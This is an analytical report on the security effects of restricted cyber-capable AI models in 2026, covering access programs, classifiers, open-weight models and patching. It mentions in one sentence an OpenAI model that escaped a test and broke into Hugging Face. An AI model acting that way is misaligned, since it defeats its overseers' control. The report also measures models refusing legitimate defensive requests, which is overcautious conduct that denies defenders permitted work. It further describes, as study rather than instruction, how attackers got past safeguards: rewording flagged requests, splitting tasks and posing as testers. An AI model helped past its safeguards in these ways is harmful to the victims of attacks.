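Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that the original members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the members had fixed.

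It gave more detail about its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| High- and critical-severity flaws in open-source software, to May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, flaws that security firms or Anthropic's staff had checked | 1,752 |
| Of the checked flaws, those confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
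| Reported flaws that the maintainers had patched | 75 |

The reviewers confirmed the high or critical rating for 62 percent of the flaws they checked. Another 28 percent were real but less serious, and 9 percent were not valid findings. In Anthropic's smaller review in April, 89 percent of the model's ratings had matched the reviewers' exactly. The 62 and 89 percent figures measure slightly different things, but the larger review suggests that Mythos Preview's severity ratings were too high more often than the April figure implied. Some of the 530 reported flaws had not gone through this review because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, and Anthropic relied on the model's ratings for those.

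Maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the reported flaws. Anthropic gives three reasons. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may have missed some patches released without an announcement. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A fairer measure would be the share of flaws patched within 90 days of each report, which Anthropic could not yet calculate in May.

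Companies fixed flaws much faster in their own code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious than the ones Mythos Preview found. Still, the difference in speed suggests that open-source projects were short of people to check and repair code, and a model that is better at finding flaws could make that shortage worse.

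### A public version with filters

On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of models like Mythos Preview. It said much the same on June 2. One week later, it released a newer model of this class to the public and said its safeguards were now "robust enough". Anthropic had worked on the safeguards for months and may simply have finished them. But it didn't set a measurable standard for "enough" in any of the three announcements, so it is hard to tell what changed that week.

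Anthropic released the new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which its technical report describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company made Fable 5 available to everyone and gave Glasswing members access to Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards lifted.

Classifiers check each request to Fable 5 for signs of work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or of an attempt to copy the model's abilities. If they find any, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, says that Fable 5 can also refuse such requests. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

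The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a complete chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to search for flaws, and some that are probably innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this last group a "safety margin". A jailbreak, which is a way around the classifiers, may unlock only something in this margin. The most dangerous kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

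In a bounty program, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test. Another outside group sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known methods, and the model complied with none. Those requests were single messages, but attackers such as GTG-1002 split their work into many harmless-looking ones. Anthropic requires permission to keep records of all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

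When Fable 5 blocks a request, sending it to Opus 4.8 annoys honest users less than refusing it would. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete the riskiest requests. But the attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Opus and weaker Claude models in serious intrusions. The arrangement therefore mainly keeps Fable 5's new abilities from attackers, while preventing misuse of the abilities Opus 4.8 already has depends on that model's own safeguards.

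### The jailbreak that took Fable offline

Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both versions down for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and its chief executive discussed the matter with US officials, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

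Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw the model. The company later gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk because it gave attackers no capability they didn't already have.

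Anthropic ran this comparison while trying to get its most important product back online, so independent tests would be better evidence. The company reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's center for testing AI models, also considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The comparison doesn't rule out that someone could have developed the jailbreak further.

Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

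Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the proposal, a jailbreak's severity depends on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would probably score low on the first criterion.

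### How vetted access works

In August 2026 Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's abilities without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that companies could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They would receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but could not ask the model to write an attack. The tool is meant only for code the customer owns, because an attacker could still use it to find flaws in someone else's code.

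Many security jobs need more freedom than that. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the cyber safeguards for users it has checked. The program has three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
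| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Every tier includes the Mythos models, so six months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, an independent researcher with a paid account could apply for a newer Mythos model and expect an answer in two days.

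Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the checks. An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization has to give its registration details and describe its security work. For Red Team Access, a testing company also has to prove its experience, for example with a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

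These checks make it harder to pose as an employee of a security firm, as GTG-1002's operators did with Claude. But a real security firm can still attack a system without permission. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. Anthropic can't easily verify this for every target, so it relies partly on the teams' honesty and on knowing whom to hold responsible.

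OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber likewise bases permissions on who the user is, and lets only a smaller group, under stronger checks, attack live systems. Anthropic similarly allows users with Defense Access to check flaws but requires Red Team Access for penetration testing. To grant the extra freedom, Anthropic changes the safeguards around the same models, while OpenAI also offers a separately trained model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

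Approved users still face some blocking. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose. It also warns approved users that the classifiers may stop some permitted work.

Monitoring continues after approval. By default, Anthropic keeps records of use, and people review the warnings its automatic systems raise. But Anthropic exempts some organizations and doesn't keep data from their internal use of the program. If one of them misused a model, or an intruder did so through its account, Anthropic would have much less data to investigate with.

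The program also tries to limit the damage from stolen API keys. In Anthropic's developer console, Red Team and Specialized users have to turn keys off and sign in another way. Defense users can have keys that expire within seven days, but only until December 15, 2026. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates had used a stolen AI key for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have ended that access at least two weeks sooner. An attacker who controls an approved employee's computer might still get in.

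Applicants who are refused can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the program's rules describe no separate appeal. Anthropic can also reduce or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An earlier version of the rules, from October, listed grounds for refusal that an applicant may be unable to change, such as the legal environment in its country. Anthropic was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might use the model for other purposes.

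### Other models held back

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level on its scale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports this and also that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2 outside the company, though its staff used it heavily for programming and other work. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the developer can still use it to build the next one.

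Both companies were also going through a voluntary federal review whose details were not public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much the review contributed to the delay.

Companies may limit a model's first release to prevent misuse, but they also do so because they lack computing power or want comments from a few customers. For example, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans two weeks after launch, until it had enough capacity. Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon first to selected users in October 2026, but that alone doesn't establish that it was worried about misuse. The release is evidence about security restrictions only if Google limited it for that reason.

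### The November pause

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. He explained that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches and was to last until the classifiers improved.

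News reports often confused Anthropic's pause in releases with a separate delay in training. Johnson's article describes a six-week delay in the release of Anthropic's latest model. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the delay was at least six weeks and applied to the training of the next model. Anthropic wanted that time to protect the model's weights from theft and to work on alignment, which includes how reliably a model follows its users' intentions. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the pause in releases, the decision relevant to misuse by customers.

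The pause may be consistent with Anthropic's confidence in June, because a more capable model needs better safeguards. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of a cyberattack depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. But when he explains the pause, he gives no figure for how often the classifiers failed or how much they have to improve. Without one, it will be difficult to judge whether Anthropic ends the pause because the classifiers are ready or because a competitor has released a better model.

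Amodei described the delays as costly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delays to hurt the company much. The rise may also have had other causes.

Much of the criticism of Anthropic at the time was about a different danger. Days before its shares began trading in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Pausing public releases doesn't stop a company from using AI this way, as the internal use of Model 2 shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

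### No known attacks through August

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models through August. The only misuse it described on these models was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The safeguards may have worked, but few people had access to Mythos, Fable had not been available for long, and Anthropic may have missed some attacks.

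Some attackers have almost certainly sent Fable hostile requests, so the finding probably means that Anthropic found no operation in which Fable gave an attacker real help. The count could also miss attackers who tried Fable, because when the classifiers pass a request to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's records may list the attacker as a user of Opus. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts these cases.

Fable was public for only about 65 days by the end of August, from June 9 to 12 and again from July 1. The September report covers about 274 days and describes five main intrusion cases. Suppose that cases were equally likely to arise at any time, and that a fifth of attackers would have chosen Fable while it was available, even if it had been no better protected than other models. The expected number of Fable cases would then be

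5 × (65 ÷ 274) × 0.2 ≈ 0.24,

and there would be a nearly 80 percent chance of seeing none. The absence of Fable from the five cases is therefore very weak evidence that its safeguards worked.

The finding would mean much more if it covered every account that Anthropic investigated for cyber misuse. The company's earlier study included 832 such accounts in a year, or about 148 every 65 days. At that rate, if a fifth of the attackers had used Fable, Anthropic should have found about 30. Finding none would be strong evidence that something had kept attackers away from Fable or hidden their use of it. Anthropic could settle which interpretation is right by publishing how many accounts it investigated in July and August and which models they used.

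Different comparisons would test the possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The safeguards stopped attackers | Hostile requests to Fable and to Opus in the same weeks, and the share of each that the safeguards blocked |
| Too few people had access to Mythos | Misuse per 1,000 users among Mythos customers and among security professionals who used Opus |
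| Attackers had too little time | Misuse in Fable's first 65 days and in the first 65 days of earlier Opus models |
| Anthropic missed the attacks | The share of realistic practice attacks that its monitoring team detects without advance warning |

Anthropic could learn even more by checking whether the attackers it caught using Opus in July and August also tried Fable, which was available to them at the time. If they never tried it, Fable's safeguards had little to do with their choice of Opus, unless the safeguards' reputation deterred them. If they tried it and returned to Opus after the classifiers blocked them, the safeguards kept Fable's best abilities from them, although they may still have harmed their victims. Anthropic would have to check soon after catching each attacker, because it deletes nearly all records of Fable use after 30 days.

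## Whether holding a model back reduces attacks

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected other developers to build similar models before long. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, explain that the company wanted trusted defenders to have a head start, meaning time with a capability before attackers can obtain its equal. The argument has three premises:

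1. The model gives attackers real uplift.
2. Attackers cannot soon get its equal elsewhere.
3. Defenders use the interval to fix things.

Each premise applies more to some attackers and defenders than to others, so a restriction can be worthwhile even if it prevents only some of the harm.

### Exploits or labor

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built exploits far more often than earlier models. Whether that would have led to many more break-ins depends on what attackers lack. If it is mainly time and staff, weaker models already give them much of what they need.

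Most reported cases suggest that AI helps attackers by doing labor for them, since they used familiar techniques and generally available models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the risk from AI is more pronounced across the whole sequence of an attack than in writing exploits, because attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that a capable model running privately could help with many tasks at once.

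Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker whose working folder OALABS Research examined. The hacker broke into at least 14 companies with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker reworded those requests and carried on. Uren thinks a model that runs on the hacker's own computer would now do as well, though nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the attacks.

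Which kind of help matters more depends on the attacker. Say a ransomware gang spends 100 hours on each victim, 5 of them on getting an exploit to work. A model that wrote the exploit instantly would save 5 hours, while a model that halved all the other work would save 47.5. For a spy service that spends 80 of its 100 hours on an exploit against a well-guarded ministry, the first model would save 80 hours and the second 10. If the service can't find an exploit at all, help with the other work won't get it in.

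A restriction on exploit-building therefore protects the ministry more than the gang's victims. But criminals might use many more exploits if they were easier to build. According to Anthropic, the main obstacle to turning a patch into an attack used to be the expertise needed to take programs apart, and Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into attacks unaided. It also got further than Opus 4.6 through a simulated company network, so keeping it from attackers also denied them some labor it could have done.

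Field cases can't settle how much harm this prevented, but they do show that attackers can cause serious harm without a Mythos model.

### Theft, older models and rival companies

Any head start from holding a model back ends when attackers get their first adequate substitute. They could also steal access to the restricted model itself, as they already do with API keys for public models. GTG-50020 tried to steal access to an unreleased Claude model and failed.

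An older model is good enough for many purposes. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes a test in which the researcher Sean Heelan had systems built on GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 attack a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.2 completed every task and Opus 4.5 failed only two. Attackers could therefore get help exploiting some previously unknown flaws before Mythos Preview existed. The result doesn't mean these older models could have built Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits, because QuickJS is much smaller than a browser.

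Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* also argues that Mythos Preview was probably not unique. Part of its evidence is that AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller models, though only after showing them the right code.

Rival companies were a more direct problem for the head start, because a company that holds back its model depends on its closest competitors to restrict theirs too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview and did equally well on the simulated network The Last Ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was ahead of the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI also restricted its models' cyber abilities, but if it had released GPT-5.5 with few safeguards, Anthropic's restriction would have given defenders a few weeks at most.

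### The lag of open-weight models

Safeguards can keep a rival's hosted model from being an easy substitute, but they are much less effective on open-weight models, which an attacker can modify and run unobserved. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6-7 months in cybersecurity (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI measured the gap by finding when the best closed models had scored about the same as the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of its general index of model capabilities.

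| Model | Cyber ECI score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 157 |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight (August 2026) | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 162 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, leaders in October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, thus scored at the level the leading closed models had reached in March or April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report these scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some come from only a few tests. A difference of two or three points may mean little.

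Epoch AI seems to have counted the six to seven months back from October, when it published the estimate. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so anyone could download a model between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about four to six months after OpenAI released those two. The shorter interval is the relevant one for a head start, because it ends when attackers can first use the substitute.

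The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has tested these models on only a few networks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

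Open-weight models may be closer to closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, 93 days behind as of December 3. But Raschka measured how long open models took to reach earlier scores, so some of the difference from Epoch AI's figure comes from the method.

A model only a few months behind can also be much less skilled when the leading models are improving quickly. In a July test of exploit-building, the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

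### Whether an open model had caught Mythos Preview

By December 2026, open-weight models had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and one had probably matched it at attacking networks.

GLM-5.3 came closest to Mythos Preview in exploit tests. Fasano and colleagues wrote on September 29 that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, is more cautious, and Epoch AI's scores support it. In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, but it was still behind those of the leading models.

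In December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Kimi and Mythos 5 performed similarly, and that neither completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so this result suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro had also caught up with the older model. AISI had turned off Mythos 5's safeguards, while Kimi ran as Moonshot offered it and refused nothing. A successful run cost about $42, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

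Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. The institute's result doesn't show that this failed, since a model can be good at moving through a network and poor at building new exploits. But users might restore what Moonshot removed by retraining the model.

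Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about seven months after the announcement. Defenders therefore probably had a head start of five to seven months over attackers who needed an unrestricted model, depending on the skill those attackers needed from it.

### Copying a model through its answers

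Restricting access to a model can also slow competitors by making the model harder to copy. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but they can also use fake accounts to collect answers from a rival's model without seeing its weights.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had detected such campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. The largest, by Alibaba, collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. All seven labs used generally available models. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so limited access seems to have protected those two models from direct copying.

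When one model's safeguards got in their way, Z.ai's researchers switched to two others whose safeguards they judged to be weaker, according to Anthropic. Before the release of GLM-5.3, they turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles. They first tried to use Fable, but its cyber safeguards interfered so much that they gave up. They then collected solutions from another American company's top model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

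Fable's safeguards evidently made copying harder, but Z.ai used other models as teachers and still released a model close to Mythos Preview. Blocking only security questions may not be enough either. Anthropic found that distilling general reasoning could give a student model dangerous cyber skills even when the collected answers contained little about security. To prevent this, a developer would have to protect all its strong models and those of its rivals, which it doesn't control.

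Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its attributions. Its report also doesn't establish how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from copying. A White House memorandum argued in April that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. A day later, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the security skills of the earlier GLM-5.1 as an example. If the memorandum is right, distillation shortens a head start but doesn't end it.

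### What six months is worth

The value of the interval depends on how quickly defenders install fixes. A simple model assumes that a patch is available at the start and that half of the remaining unpatched systems install it every *h* months. After *t* months,

share of systems still exposed = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

If the share of systems exposed halves every two months, a six-month head start leaves 12.5 percent of systems exposed. If it halves every six months, the same head start leaves 50 percent exposed.

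| Months for half the remaining systems to patch (*h*) | Exposed after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 | 84% | 71% | 50% |

Exposure depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so patching twice as fast reduces it as much as keeping the model secret for twice as long. With *h* at six months, extending a six-month head start to a year reduces exposure from 50 to 25 percent. Cutting *h* to three months while keeping the six-month head start has the same effect, and faster patching also helps against attackers who never needed the restricted model.

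In practice, the patch isn't ready on the first day, because someone has to find the flaw, check it and write a fix. Open-source maintainers struggled to keep up with Project Glasswing's reports. If a fix takes two months to appear, four months remain for installing it. Exposure at the end is then 25 percent instead of 12.5 percent when *h* is two, and 63 percent instead of 50 percent when *h* is six.

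Flaws also keep arriving. A flaw that defenders discover in the last week gets almost none of the head start. If discoveries are spread evenly over *T* months, and each patch comes out at once, the average exposure at the end is

*h* ÷ (*T* × ln 2) × (1 − 0.5^(*T*/*h*)).

For a six-month head start, this gives 42 percent when *h* is two and 72 percent when *h* is six. If defenders found all the flaws in a single batch at the start, 12.5 and 50 percent would be left. Defenders with a strong model keep finding flaws, so 42 and 72 percent are probably closer to reality.

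Attackers can also use patches to find vulnerabilities, sometimes before users can install the patches. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

Once a patch is public, the risk depends on how quickly attackers can turn it into an exploit. If they need a week, about 92 percent of systems are still exposed when *h* is two months, and 97 percent when *h* is six. A restricted model that finds thousands of flaws can therefore lead to thousands of patches that attackers study with weaker models. Leaving the flaws unpatched would be worse in the long run, but defenders need to deliver and install fixes quickly to benefit. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer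 jyn regards deploying the fixes as the hard part that remains, now that models can help find and repair flaws.

The formula estimates the share of systems left unpatched, but an intruder may need only one. If a company has 20 machines and each independently has a 12.5 percent chance of being unpatched, the chance that at least one is unpatched is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or 93 percent. Companies usually patch many machines together, so the real figure would be lower, but even a small share of unpatched systems across the internet can leave many organizations vulnerable. Patching also tends to slow toward the end, because the last systems include forgotten machines and devices whose makers no longer issue updates.

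The organizations with early access are often those that patch fastest. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Schneier on Security calls it sensible to let the largest software makers patch first. But it warns that an attacker with the right expertise could use such a model against medical devices, industrial equipment or regional banking software, which the early users may not know enough to check. A six-month head start would do little to protect those systems if they also take years to update.

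### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been a disaster

The release of GLM-5.3's weights let both sides of the open-weights debate test their predictions. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argued in early autumn that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He thought it would have led to more security incidents, speeding up existing trends but not creating a new level of danger. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, with little visible effect.

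Lambert was answering people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos" as attackers gained zero-days for nearly all software. On October 30, after a wave of critical flaws in popular software, Lambert largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted he was nervous about it. He also conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes ahead.

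The little apparent harm since GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence than Lambert first suggested. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months when GLM-5.3's weights came out, so the lack of harm could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that this head start worked. Reports of attacks also often appear months late. A better test would compare software that early users had searched for vulnerabilities and patched with similar software that they hadn't. If attackers using open models did much more damage to the unsearched software, the head start probably protected the patched software.

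The wave of disclosures in October doesn't prove the opposite either. Defenders who find more flaws also disclose more of them, so disclosures can rise without a matching rise in attacks.

Z.ai defends open release by arguing that everyone's software is vulnerable to attack, so everyone needs an "open shield" (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company told Baptista and Chen that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, not just a few closed-model companies. This is a serious objection to a restriction that favors large firms, although Z.ai also benefits when developers adopt its models.

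Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but they argue that its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people away from free competitors, but its concern about weak safeguards has some outside support. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its restrictions (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

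Uren instead concludes from the spread of these models that keeping dangerous ones from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and he wants governments to concentrate on improving security. He is probably right about the long run, since every capability level so far has reached open models within a year. But an imperfect barrier can still make things harder in the meantime, as it did for Z.ai and for the forum members who complained about safeguards. However, most of the attackers in Talos's logs easily got help from public models.

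Cost also stops being much of a barrier once a good open-weight model exists. The AI Security Institute estimated that an attempt on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants privacy. Maier puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, far too large for an ordinary computer. A lone hacker would probably have to rent access from a hosting company, which could keep records and close the account, while a state service could run the model itself.

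The best argument for caution about open weights is that a developer can still release a model after delaying it, but can't recall the weights once they are published. Before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would change or use the model. It held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. In the simple patching model, 84 percent of systems are still exposed after two weeks when *h* is two months, and 94 percent when *h* is six months.

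The irreversibility of a release justifies delaying it only while the delay achieves something. Once attackers can download an equally capable model, withholding another one mostly affects honest users. By then the leading closed models have moved ahead again, so developers face the same choice with each new generation, and defenders get another few months to patch.

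## What limits on access cost defenders and outsiders

Restrictions hinder legitimate users immediately, whether or not they slow attackers. Security workers lose time when models refuse their requests, and people without access to the strongest models depend on those who have it.

### Refusals in a competition and in a real break-in

The most detailed measurement of refusals comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from the students, all of them legitimate. Three AI models refused 12.2 percent overall, but much more often for some kinds of work:

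| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests. These averages suggest that only about 120 requests contained such words, and those requests may also have been for riskier help.

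Models refused 21.8 percent of requests from students who said they had permission and 11.6 percent from students who didn't say so. When the researchers removed the claims of permission from the first group's requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. The second comparison is better evidence that the claims themselves led the models to refuse more often.

Suspicion of users who say they are testing defenses is understandable, since GTG-1002's operators told Claude the same thing. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites another study in which people got AI agents to treat requests as legitimate security testing. Because such claims are so easy to fake, there is good reason to check users' identities separately.

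The competition figures are weak evidence about refusals in late 2026, because the three models date from 2024 and Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals. All the researchers worked for Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the passwords and keys in the log from leaving its systems. AI let the company finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

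Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company has a commercial interest in open models, but its advice to prepare a local model before an emergency is sensible. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article on Cisco's Talos blog, points out that most organizations lack the expertise to switch to a local model so quickly.

Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 treat log analysis, incident response and malware analysis as benign, so blocking them would be a classifier error. But Fable 5 deliberately blocks penetration testing and bug bounty work. More accurate classifiers could correct the errors, but professional testers would still need an exemption.

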